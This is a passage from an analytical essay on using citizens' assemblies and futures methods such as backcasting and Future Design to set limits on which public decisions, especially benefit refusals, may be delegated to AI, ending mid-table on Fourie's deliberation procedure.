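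The members were satisfied with this arrangement. The 39 who completed an exit survey rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and one of the members' proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This doesn't prove that anyone steered them, because people often warm to a technology once they understand it. To tell whether the members were steered or had simply learned more, researchers would need a second group that heard from different experts. The members' own ratings are weak evidence because people can't easily notice which experts are missing.

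A university was still a sensible choice of host. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 57 percent had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42 percent for the Swiss authorities and 10 percent for technology companies.

For a red line on benefits, the ministry will probably have to pay for the deliberation, since its conduct is in question and it is the body that can promise to change. It should then leave the rest of the process to others. Ovadya and colleagues note that a third party with expertise in deliberation often runs such processes, and compare its role to that of an election-system vendor. A committee that includes both claimants' groups and supporters of automation could pick the first witnesses, and the people deliberating could call others.

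Sometimes there is no public commissioner. Austin writes that in September 2026, leaders of the main US AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House under which they would regulate themselves, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own body to coordinate testing and incident reports. There was no legislation and no public vote. A foundation could pay for an assembly on the same questions, but nobody with the power to decide them would have promised to respond to it.

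### How much power the commissioner hands over

A commissioner can promise anything from listening to the participants to doing what they decide. Ovadya and colleagues sort these promises using the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much of a decision an existing authority has transferred to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the levels apply just as well to decisions to refuse benefits.

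| Level | What the democratic process does | Example for benefit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The ministry writes the rule alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | Members make recommendations, and the ministry uses them as it sees fit |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Members write the rule, which takes effect unless the ministry amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
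| L3 | Binds the authority | The rule takes effect unless a process agreed beforehand finds it infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A new assembly with binding powers meets whenever an agency proposes to automate another kind of refusal |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | A system of public bodies that check one another decides when and how assemblies meet |

Most exercises companies have run so far are at L1. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic trained a research model on an edited version of the principles and later used one of them in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the project could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them. This would have required a further commitment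 from the company but no change in what the public contributed.

The levels measure only power. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, reaches L4 on those posts, though its designers never meant it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a separate assessment of a process's quality, including whether participants are representative and well informed. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process could bind an authority to a bad decision.

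The Swiss assembly was at L1 at most. The EPFL AI Center, which has no authority over Swiss law, calls the proposals a working basis to inform academic and political reflection. The federal government did not ask for them.

L1 is too weak for a red line, because a ministry under pressure to save money will find it easiest to set aside the recommendations that restrict it. L3 is hard to promise, since a ministry normally cannot bind parliament. A ministry could realistically offer L2 by promising either to adopt the members' rule by a certain date or to give reasons that fall under grounds it had published before the assembly met. It could also limit the risk by making the commitment temporary. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a process whose results bind for two years.

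### How the Swiss organisers drew 40 members

The Swiss organisers started with 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had selected at random, balanced by age and sex. They wrote to each person, inviting them to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would give up two weekends for an assembly. They received 734 replies, and 177 of the respondents were interested and available. The organisers therefore drew the assembly's 40 members from about 2.5 percent of the people they had written to.

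People who volunteer for four days of discussion about AI differ from people who only answer a survey about it, and both groups probably differ from people who throw the invitation away. The EPFL AI Center's published figures show the first difference.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
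| Placing themselves at 8–10 on a left–right scale of 0–10 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The pool had too many graduates, too many people from Vaud (where EPFL is) and too few people on the political right. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, based on population statistics and the replies they had received. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match all the targets as closely as possible. When someone declined the invitation, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

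Education shows roughly how this works. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, and they got 15 of the 40 seats, compared with the 20 or so expected from a simple draw. If education had been the only thing to correct, each graduate would have had about a 17 percent chance of a seat and everyone else 28 percent, compared with 23 percent for all under a simple draw. The final share of graduates is lower even than among the survey respondents. This is consistent with the organisers' aim of partly matching the population, since people who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably better educated than the population.

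The political correction is harder to judge. Of the 37 members who gave a political position, three placed themselves at 8 or above. One more or one fewer would have changed their share by nearly three percentage points, so the improvement from 6.8 to 8.1 percent could easily be due to chance.

Weights can also correct only for traits that the questionnaire asked about and the organisers chose to use. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI. If those people are also more afraid of being judged by a machine, an assembly could match the population on age, sex, education and politics and still be less worried about delegation than the population is. Paying members well and visiting households that didn't answer the letter would probably help more than refining the draw.

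### What a group of 40 will miss

Even if everyone who received a letter agreed to take part, a small group could still miss some kinds of people by chance. Suppose 5 percent of the population has a particular disability. In a simple random draw, each seat has a 95 percent chance of going to someone without it. The chance that all 40 seats go to people without it is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent. With 100 seats, it falls to about 0.6 percent.

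| Share of the population | Chance of no member in 40 | Chance of no member in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% |

A population contains many minorities of this size, and each has a 13 percent chance of being absent from a group of 40. If ten of them are unrelated to one another, the group will lack at least one about three times in four. Organisers can reserve places for minorities they have thought of, so this risk matters most for those they have overlooked.

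The problem also gets worse if members of the minority are reluctant to volunteer. If they are half as likely as other people to do so, they make up about 2.6 percent of the pool, and the chance that none of them gets one of the 40 seats rises from 13 to about 35 percent.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes samples of tens or hundreds of people as a historic limit of such assemblies, and suggests that AI tools could overcome it by helping far more people deliberate. Larger numbers solve the problem of samples being unrepresentative by chance, but not the bias that arises when some people are reluctant to take part, so a million volunteers can be as unlike the population as 177.

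### When those most affected are outvoted

A representative assembly may still be unfair to the people its decision affects most. If 5 percent of adults claim a benefit, a representative group of 40 contains two claimants, who can be outvoted 38 to 2. The other 38 will never receive one of the refusals they are discussing. They might let machines refuse claims to save tax money, or ban this on principle and leave claimants with officials who make more mistakes.

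The Swiss members illustrate the problem. Very few of them were unemployed, and most of their households had enough money or more than enough. The organisers had written to people aged 16 and over, but according to the published age groups, all 40 members were at least 18. This assembly was not asked about benefits, but if it had been, these 40 people would have been an odd group to decide how the state should treat the poor. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI systems in the United States make decisions that can affect tens of millions of people on low incomes, on matters such as food assistance and disability payments.

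Two claimants with a good argument can sometimes persuade the other 38 members of an assembly, because members listen to each other, as defenders of sortition can point out. But relying on this puts a heavy burden on the two, who may not want to describe their finances to strangers and may disagree with each other. One may want a machine that pays within an hour, while the other may want an official she can tell about her illness.

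A commissioner could instead call claimants as witnesses, which costs little but gives them no vote. It could convene a separate panel of claimants and require both groups to agree, but then no rule might ever pass. Or it could reserve more seats for claimants than their share of the population would give them, perhaps 10 of the 40. The assembly would then no longer resemble the public, and taxpayers could fairly object that they have an interest too. Reserving seats seems the best of these options if the organisers publish the claimants' votes separately, so everyone can see whether the result depends on the extra seats and whether claimants support it.

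The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and proposes studying enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly breaks up after a few weekends, but a claimants' union or disability organisation is still there if a minister quietly proposes an exception to the rule three years later. This is a good reason to involve such organisations from the start, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to them, because plenty of people affected by AI belong to no organisation, and leaders' views may differ from their members'.

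### Local, national and standing bodies

Whether to convene a local or national assembly depends on who has to follow the red line. A city council can convene a local assembly about its own housing list and adopt the result at its next meeting, but the council has no power over a national benefit. Decisions under national law need a national assembly, which is slower and more expensive and has to deal with a ministry that has more to lose.

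DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on deliberative assemblies, says more than 1,000 have been held worldwide. Most assemblies meet once, but interest in permanent ones is growing. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a chapter on how the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris drafts its proposals with others. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) presents assemblies as new democratic institutions for cities and regions.

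A standing body is especially useful for setting delegation red lines because agencies keep finding new things to automate. At L4, each proposal would bring the question back to the public without a minister having to agree. A standing body would also retain knowledge of what earlier members decided and why. Its members could become insiders too close to the ministry, so they would need to rotate.

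### Designs for a global assembly

Most limits on delegation do not need global agreement. Britain can keep AI out of decisions to refuse benefits whatever Finland does. But a country's willingness to keep a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons may depend on whether its rivals keep it.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, apply this reasoning to the race to build more powerful AI. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. On this view, companies and countries need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators who check what the companies are doing can provide some of that assurance.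 But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness whom all sides find credible. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

This could matter for military red lines. An assembly cannot inspect a missile base, so it could at most supply an agreed limit for inspectors to check against. The US and Chinese governments would each have to believe that the other did not help choose the members or the experts.

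Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (2023). By August 2026, Landemore feared there might not be time to organise the global assembly. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* therefore sets out a plan with three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

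The plan begins with a consultation through the AI models that people already use. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. The models would ask users, among other things, what AI should never be allowed to do, and would combine the answers into an interim draft within months. The draft could report regional differences instead of averaging them out. In the next tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online in real time, with AI systems facilitating, and could replace parts of it. The slowest tier consists of local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural convener of the global assembly.

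The faster tiers have some precedent. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude in 159 countries within a week. In 2022 Meta held small-group online discussions about bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries.

Landemore acknowledges that the users of a few AI products may not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers have biases of their own. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. She adds that it may be impossible to trace how a model turned millions of answers into one text. Having several models debate each other would help only somewhat, because a handful of companies would control them all. No court would enforce the result, but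 Landemore expects it to gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

On representation, she answers that the people who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. That is true, but the correction often took more than a century, and the case for starting with the quick consultation is that there may be only a few years. If so, the slower tiers may never happen, and the interim draft will be the final one. The commissioner's choices in this first tier also look poor. The companies would provide both the channel for the questions and the models that summarise the answers, even though the consultation is about what their own products must never do. The consultation could show which limits people around the world bring up unprompted, but it should not settle any of them.

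The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several dozen organisations, starts from existing institutions. Its white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, appeared in July 2026 to coincide with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes a design that combines participation organised from the top by global institutions, community assemblies organised from below, and "docking points" that connect the two. At a docking point, governments have to make room in the official process for the results of public deliberation. Davies asks leaders to commit to hearing and considering those results, which would be L1 on the Democracy Levels.

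Community assemblies do more to include people whom a lottery would miss than a single global body of a few hundred people does, because someone who lives far from any capital could take part in one. But their results are hard to combine. Hundreds of assemblies that ask different questions and choose their members differently will not produce one answer about, for example, whether machines may refuse people benefits, unless some of them first agree on a shared question.

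Organisers can hold an assembly across borders. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) reported that one was being set up with an initial focus on climate. A year later, a global assembly on climate and food security had finished its transnational sessions, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Work on AI is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

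## Working back from desired futures to limits

Once an assembly has met, it needs a way to turn what its members care about into a list of decisions that machines may not make. A list of their fears could be narrow, because many people's fears about AI come from the same few films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them in science or technology programmes. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. Students easily came up with bad futures, such as robot uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third of them sometimes just named a film or series ("Like the Matrix!") and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would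 be safer.

A list of such fears would probably have killer robots near the top and leave out disability payments. Fears are also ambiguous. Two members may both dread automated refusals, one because the machine might be wrong and the other because there would be nobody to talk to. A more accurate machine would reassure only the first. A facilitator can uncover this difference by asking both how a refusal ought to go, and only the second member's concern supports a red line.

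*Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (Mitra, 2026) makes a related argument about search engines. Mitra writes that researchers who define a good system by attributes such as fairness avoid the more political question of what a good society is. If an image search for "CEO" shows too few women, they adjust the ranking. Someone who started from the society they wanted might instead use part of the results page to explain how employers came to undervalue women's work. Mitra's own goal is a society without domination. Plenty of assembly members would want something else, but to set a red line they only have to agree on how one kind of encounter with the state should go.

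### Backcasting and futures workshops

Backcasting means starting from a desired future and working backwards to what people must do or rule out now. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* illustrates it with road traffic. Planners who expect traffic to grow by 50 percent in ten years build more roads, which helps make the forecast come true. If they backcast instead, they might decide that traffic should fall by 20 percent and look for policies to achieve this. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed the method for looking 20 to 100 years ahead.

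To backcast, a group first agrees on a purpose and a date. It describes life at that date in enough detail that people could later tell whether it had come true. It describes the present in the same terms and lists conditions it cannot control, such as an ageing population. Then it works backwards, asking what would have to be in place just before the desired future, and what before that, until it reaches something somebody could do this year. Finally, it looks for side effects and revises the desired future if they are too bad. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises groups to explore a range of possible futures beforehand, so that the desired one isn't simply a projection of today.

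Working back from a desired future normally produces a list of things to do. To find limits as well, the group can ask of each decision along the way whether that future could still come true if a machine made the decision and never made a mistake. If not, the decision is a candidate for a red line. If it could, but only with a very accurate machine, the group needs an accuracy standard instead.

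The writer Robert Jungk developed the futures workshop for ordinary citizens. Participants first criticise the present, then invent futures without worrying about money or feasibility, and finally look for parts of those futures that they could carry out. *Design Considerations for Data Daemons* (2021) describes a project on managing personal data that began with such a workshop.

In a scenario workshop, a format from the Danish Board of Technology, participants start with several futures that the organisers have written. Residents, officials, businesspeople and technical experts criticise these scenarios, then write a vision and a plan of their own. Vicsek and Pinter's students might have found this easier than starting from scratch. The format also gives the organisers a lot of influence, because they write the scenarios.

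Pictures can help, but they may draw attention to the wrong things. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) describes workshops in which eight groups used AI-generated images to discuss future cities. The groups often worked out what things would look like and where they would be, but paid less sustained attention to what the technology was for and when people would use it. A picture of a bright, friendly benefits office would not show who had refused a claim. A facilitator would do better to ask members to write down, hour by hour, what happens to one applicant after a refusal.

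### Speaking for people not yet born

Some harms of delegation build up slowly. An agency may save money in the first year that it automates refusals, while the loss of experienced caseworkers might not matter for twenty years. Many of the people whom that loss would harm cannot attend an assembly, because they are infants or not yet born. In Future Design, which the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed, some participants speak for them as an "imaginary future generation".

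*Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo et al., 2017) reports a laboratory game in which each group of three represented a generation and had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid its members more and one that left more for later groups. Only 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 percent of groups that included a representative of future generations.

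The best-known field trials took place in Yahaba, a Japanese town of about 27,000 people. In the first, Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) had groups of present-day residents negotiate with groups who spoke for future residents. *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019) describes the second, which ran from January to March 2017 and had every participant play both parts. The organisers wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen residents and took the first 26 who accepted. The participants formed four groups and met three times, for two and a half hours each, to plan the town's public housing or public buildings for 2050.

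In the first session, participants argued as themselves. In the second, they wore happi coats, which are short Japanese festival jackets, and argued as if they were living in 2050 at their current ages. In the third, they could take either standpoint but had to explain their proposals and write advice to the next generation.

After each session, participants rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (very much agree). When speaking as residents of 2050, they saw the town's population as a more serious problem than before (4.48, up from 4.00) and welfare as slightly less serious (4.39, down from 4.62). Agreement that "the people of today" were responsible for the issues rose from 3.25 after the second session to 4.00 after the third. By then, 14 of the 20 respondents gave the same rating for how far they had thought as present residents and how far they had thought as future ones. Hara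 and colleagues take this as a sign that one person can hold both standpoints at once.

These are small changes in a small group, and most were only marginally significant. There was no control group that met three times without the role-play, so participants might have changed their views just from discussing the town for longer. The statement about responsibility is also ambiguous, because someone playing a resident of 2050 could take "the people of today" to mean the people of 2050. The town still used Future Design for its main administrative plan in 2019, according to Osaka University.

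The drop in concern about welfare could be a problem for an assembly on benefits. Hara and colleagues suggest that a town's finances and population pass from one generation to the next, whereas each generation can deal with welfare for itself. That may be sensible for a town plan, but a member who spends an afternoon imagining life in 2050 could lose sight of the applicant who cannot pay next week's rent, so the group should also hear from current claimants.

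A larger experiment gives better evidence that the role itself has an effect. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations*, surveyed 950 people in Taiwan about climate policy. They randomly chose half to answer five open-ended questions about future generations and take on the role before choosing between policies. This increased the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 percent. They also review less encouraging results. In Bangladesh the method worked in rural areas but had little effect on city residents, and another study found no effect on people's willingness to donate to environmental organisations.

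It is fairly clear that future people would want today's carbon tax, because they would get a cooler climate that others had already paid for. It is much less clear whether a benefits claimant in 2050 would want a human official to decide her claim. Participants can imagine being that claimant, but they can't check whether they imagined her correctly.

### Simulated futures

People may also behave differently than they expect. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose putting people in simulated futures. Researchers would randomly assign participants to different versions of a future technology or its rules, and compare their attitudes and behaviour.

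The simplest simulation is a written description. Researchers can also add pictures or virtual reality, stage a situation, or build an entire environment, like the desert stations where crews rehearse life on Mars. In one staged experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss. The robot blinked automatically, but researchers watching through cameras secretly made its decisions.

Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own work on self-driving cars, which they began well before such cars were common. They asked what a car should do if it could not avoid hitting someone. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they thought as citizens, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. A red line on benefits could create the same conflict. Someone might vote for human decisions in an assembly and then prefer the faster machine when she needs money.

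An experiment could test people's stated preference for a human official. Participants would apply for a small grant of real money. Some of those refused would get written reasons from a machine, and the others would get the same reasons from an official who could change the result. Researchers would then record who appealed, who supplied the missing information and which process each person chose for a second application. The preference would carry more weight if people still held it after waiting a week for an official.

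Rahwan and colleagues warn that such experiments can fail in three ways. Participants may fail to act as future users would. The real technology may turn out differently from the simulated one, as happened with early surveys about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind. And society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. They therefore advise researchers to study technologies that have at least reached a small prototype, and effects that appear quickly. For AI, they suggest narrow uses such as autonomous medical triage rather than civilisation-wide scenarios. Automated refusals meet this standard because Finland already uses them, but the gradual loss of caseworkers' skills would take far longer than any experiment.

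### The missing evidence on AI

There seems to be no published experiment showing that thinking about desired futures changes which decisions people would keep from machines. The Yahaba participants discussed buildings and the Taiwanese respondents discussed a tax. The closest Future Design study on a technology concerned a method of making porous glass. Asia Research News' *Using ‘time travel’ to think about technology* reports that participants' views of the method's feasibility and potential changed significantly when they took the perspective of future generations, but the study did not cover a technology that makes judgments about people.

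A few groups have used futures methods on AI itself. In *Entangled AI*, Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) ran a backcasting exercise with 16 Hungarian experts in the summer of 2022. According to Corvinus University, the group spent several days imagining an ideal future for 2060 and the steps towards it. The experts wanted AI to be closely interconnected with people, society and nature, and thought that humans could shape it. This vision is much too general for a caseworker to apply as a rule, and the opinions of 16 experts are no guide to what the public would say. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople in several countries what would make generative AI socially desirable, and the participants suggested measures. So laypeople can get from a desirable future to practical proposals, but researchers need a comparison group to find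 out whether they would have made the same proposals without discussing that future.

In a simple test, organisers could give all participants the same evidence about automated decisions, then have half begin with their fears and half with a desired future. Suppose 40 percent of the first half and 60 percent of the second would vote to ban automated refusals. Researchers would need about 95 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and more if participants deliberated in groups, because members influence one another. A single assembly of 40 would therefore be too small. Until someone runs such a test, the case for starting with desired futures rests on the clearer reasons this approach produces, which anyone can examine in a worked example.

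### From a wish about refusals to a limit

Suppose an assembly agrees on a future in which, by 2040, anyone refused public help can get the reasons from a person who is accountable for the refusal. The members then ask what must be true for this to happen.

First, a person must know the reasons. An official who reads out a machine's grounds for refusing a claim isn't giving their own reasons. Second, that person must have been able to decide differently in this case. An official who could not have prevented the refusal can apologise for it but can't really answer for it. Third, both conditions must already be met when the refusal takes effect, because the applicant may go hungry or lose her home while she waits for someone to take responsibility. A person, not a machine, must therefore make the decision to refuse, even if the machine is more accurate.

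The third step is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a machine refuses the claim, but the next morning the applicant can phone an official who has the power to reverse the refusal. If the official reviews the case and upholds the refusal, the official becomes answerable for it. A member who finds this good enough would support only a right to reach such an official, the weaker rule that Robodebt pointed to. The main argument against this rule is that many people won't call, because they are too ill or ashamed or assume the computer must be right, and nobody will ever answer for their refusals. The assembly should debate this step at length, because the choice between a red line and an ordinary safeguard depends on it.

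If the members accept all three steps, they can go through the ministry's list of decisions.

| Decision | May a machine make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the full amount claimed | Yes | There is no refusal to explain |
| Ask for a missing document | Yes, within a time limit | Endless requests would amount to a refusal |
| Close a claim because the document never came | No | The applicant gets nothing |
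| Find an applicant ineligible | No | This is a refusal |
| Pay less than the applicant claimed | No | This refuses part of the claim |
| Stop or cut a payment | No | The claimant loses help she relied on |
| Rank claims on a fund that may run out | No, if the ranking settles who gets paid | Paying one applicant means refusing another |

The limit treats approvals and denials differently because the desired future does. People who get everything they asked for rarely need someone to justify the decision to them, so a machine may approve claims. There may be other reasons to restrict automated approvals, such as fraud or the hardship caused when an agency pays by mistake and later wants the money back. Members who care about those problems would have to expand their description of the future to cover them.

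Letting a machine approve claims also greatly reduces the staff time the red line requires. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, a machine can approve 80,000 of them, and officials decide the rest at half an hour each. The officials then spend 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each. If they had to decide every claim, they would need 50,000 hours, or about 31 jobs.

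However, officials would see only claims that the machine had not approved, and they might start to treat that as evidence against the applicant. The agency could also send them a few thousand claims that the machine would have approved, without marking which ones, so that officials could infer less from receiving a claim.

Deriving a limit this way can also show members that they asked for too much. Under this limit, Finland's Kela would have to stop its automatic refusals over missing bank statements. Members who think that goes too far can narrow the desired future to refusals that involve judgment, while others may want to keep it as it is. Members will then know what they disagree about before they vote, and drafters will know what the legal text has to protect.

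### Deciding before the effects are known

David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma that applies to any early limit. While a technology is new, a society can still change its course but doesn't know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on it. An assembly that bans automated refusals early might be banning something harmless, and one that waits might find that the agency has already dismissed its caseworkers.

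Rahwan and colleagues mention two possible solutions, keeping regulation flexible and predicting the effects as early as possible. Flexibility is hard to reconcile with a red line, though a fixed date for reviewing the line would help. Prediction is easier when countries automate at different times, because a British assembly, for example, could call Finnish claimants as witnesses. If a technology is new everywhere, the assembly would have to rely on simulations.

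Starting from a desired future makes the dilemma less severe, because the argument about refusals depends on a guess about how people experience them rather than on an error rate that nobody knows yet. Some applicants might find it less humiliating to hear "no" from a machine than from an official who lives on their street, and researchers could study now whether they do.

### Who writes the futures

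A second objection is that powerful institutions may already have supplied the futures from which the public chooses. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call such visions "sociotechnical imaginaries", which Vicsek and Pinter summarise as collective visions of desirable futures that institutions keep stable and that make certain technological projects seem legitimate. If a welfare ministry offered an assembly four attractive scenarios for 2040, all with automated refusals, the members could choose only how refusals were automated.

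University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling's argument that people with power over technological choices, rather than technology itself, determine the future, and that these people benefit when everyone else thinks the outcome is inevitable. Smith and Stirling want to support a wider range of technological paths and let more people help choose among them.

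Members would probably do better to start with several scenarios by rival authors than to write their own futures from scratch, because people who struggle to imagine a good future with AI will borrow one from somewhere, quite possibly from advertising. A claimants' union could write one scenario, the ministry another and a software supplier a third, and at least one should describe a well-run agency that automates very little. Members could then criticise these and write their own. In Yahaba, town hall staff ran the discussions, which was reasonable for a plan about public buildings, but a ministry's staff would be a poor choice to run an assembly on the ministry's own refusals.

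Public consultation can also come too late to affect the decision. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (Palmås, Benner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several regions, organisers consulted the public about genetically modified crops only after developers had set their technical and commercial plans. The debate then polarised around risk and trust, when it could have been about what people wanted from farming. If a ministry has already signed a ten-year contract for software that refuses claims, its assembly will have little left to decide, however good the scenarios are.

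### When people get used to machines

People's values may also change. At a 2026 event where visitors talked with characters from the future, the EU Policy Lab (2026) asked which policies would support future EU citizens. Participants pointed out that it is hard to make policy for people whose values are largely unknown. Rahwan and colleagues give examples of technologies that changed what people found acceptable. The contraceptive pill altered norms about premarital sex and women's work, and machines that keep the heart and lungs of brain-dead patients functioning changed how doctors and patients thought about the end of life. By 2050, demanding reasons from a human official might seem old-fashioned.

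But people can come to accept something for good or bad reasons. They may learn that machines treat them well, or they may forget the alternative or stop complaining because complaints achieve nothing. Rahwan and colleagues' example of online privacy looks more like acceptance for bad reasons, since technology companies collected vast amounts of personal data while people failed to change their habits to protect themselves. To tell the two kinds of acceptance apart, researchers would have to ask people who have recently dealt with both a machine and an official, and few such people will remain if every agency automates.

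Automating a decision later is easier than returning it to people, which is a reason to keep some decisions human for now, even if later generations may not want that. An agency that still employs caseworkers can automate its refusals whenever the public changes its mind, but one that dismissed them years ago cannot easily go back. Meanwhile, some applicants may wait longer or suffer mistakes that a machine would have avoided, so the assembly should ask those applicants whether keeping the choice open is worth the delays and mistakes.

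## Deliberating and voting on a red line

Assembly members who work back from a desired future end up with a list of possible limits and a fair idea of where they disagree. They still have to test the limits against evidence and agree on a text. Assemblies usually do this in a set order: members learn about the subject, question experts who disagree with one another, talk in small groups, draft proposals and vote on them. The facilitator who runs the sessions makes many small choices, some of which can largely determine the result.

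### Learning and hearing experts

Members start with background reading. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) points out that information packs are often long and full of text, so people with more time and education are more likely to read them. It suggests using AI to turn the packs into podcasts or videos, as long as human experts choose and check the evidence.

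The facilitator also decides how to present the error rates. Members may react differently if they hear that a system correctly approves 98 percent of eligible applicants than if they hear that it wrongly refuses 2 percent. Giving counts alongside the officials' record is safer. For example, the facilitator could say that out of 1,000 eligible applicants, the system wrongly refuses 20 and officials wrongly refuse 50.

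Personal testimony can matter more than any statistic. Chwalisz and colleagues describe the testimony of people affected by abortion law as one of the most consequential moments of Ireland's assembly on the subject. An assembly on benefits should also hear from people affected, but if the only witness is a woman who was wrongly refused benefits by a machine, members will mostly picture machines making mistakes. They should also hear from someone who was wrongly refused by a tired official.

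Members need to hear from an expert who thinks a machine should never refuse claims, however accurate it is, and from one who disagrees. Experts can seem opposed without disagreeing about this. A software supplier and a claimants' lawyer, for example, may argue about accuracy but agree that a sufficiently accurate machine could refuse claims. The facilitator can find out by asking each expert what error rate would change their mind. A lawyer who answers "1 percent" wants an accuracy standard, while one who says that no rate would be low enough is defending a red line.

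Members usually have more questions than the experts have time to answer, so someone has to choose which ones to ask. Chwalisz and colleagues favour a proposal to let AI cut the list to a manageable length. This saves time, but the AI could drop an awkward question that only one member thought of. Members could instead choose the questions themselves and send the rest to the experts for written answers.

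### Small groups and drafting

The facilitator decides who sits together during the discussions. If the commissioner has reserved ten of the 40 seats for claimants, the facilitator can seat two at each of five tables. Seating the claimants together first would let them compare experiences before they have to explain themselves to everyone else, and there is usually time for both arrangements.

Confident speakers tend to dominate discussions. To prevent this, an online platform from Stanford University gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time. Chwalisz and colleagues object that some people need longer than others to make the same point, and that a strict limit may make anxious members withdraw. Facilitators in Japan have tried a gentler method, in which each member answers questions after an expert's talk from an AI tool called Cartographer about what they think and what they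 don't yet understand. The group reads the answers on a shared screen before talking, which brings in the quieter members. But Shutaro Aoyama, one of the tool's developers, warns that the order of its questions and the wording of its summaries shape what people think, and that in the worst case a well-designed interface would present the tool's words as the members' own.

Bias enters drafting mainly when facilitators merge proposals. Suppose one group proposes that machines may not refuse claims, and another proposes that they may not do so without a human check. A facilitator short of time might combine these as "refusals need human oversight". Both groups may accept that sentence, but it drops the first group's ban. Participants should vote on the two proposals separately. This takes more time, and the Swiss assembly had only one day to draft and approve its 20 proposals.

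### A procedure for judging one AI system

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) sets out a complete procedure for deliberating on a single AI system. It has three stages, which Fourie calls spaces, and each step produces a document. A welfare ministry could use the procedure to examine software that refuses sickness-benefit claims.

| Space | Steps | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinative | Define the mandate; select participants; set rules, including what happens without consensus; appoint facilitators | Terms of reference, stakeholder map, process charter, note on the facilitators |
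| Communicative | Brief the participants; agree on the process; define the terms; judge the system's effects | Briefing, roadmap, working definitions, log of arguments |
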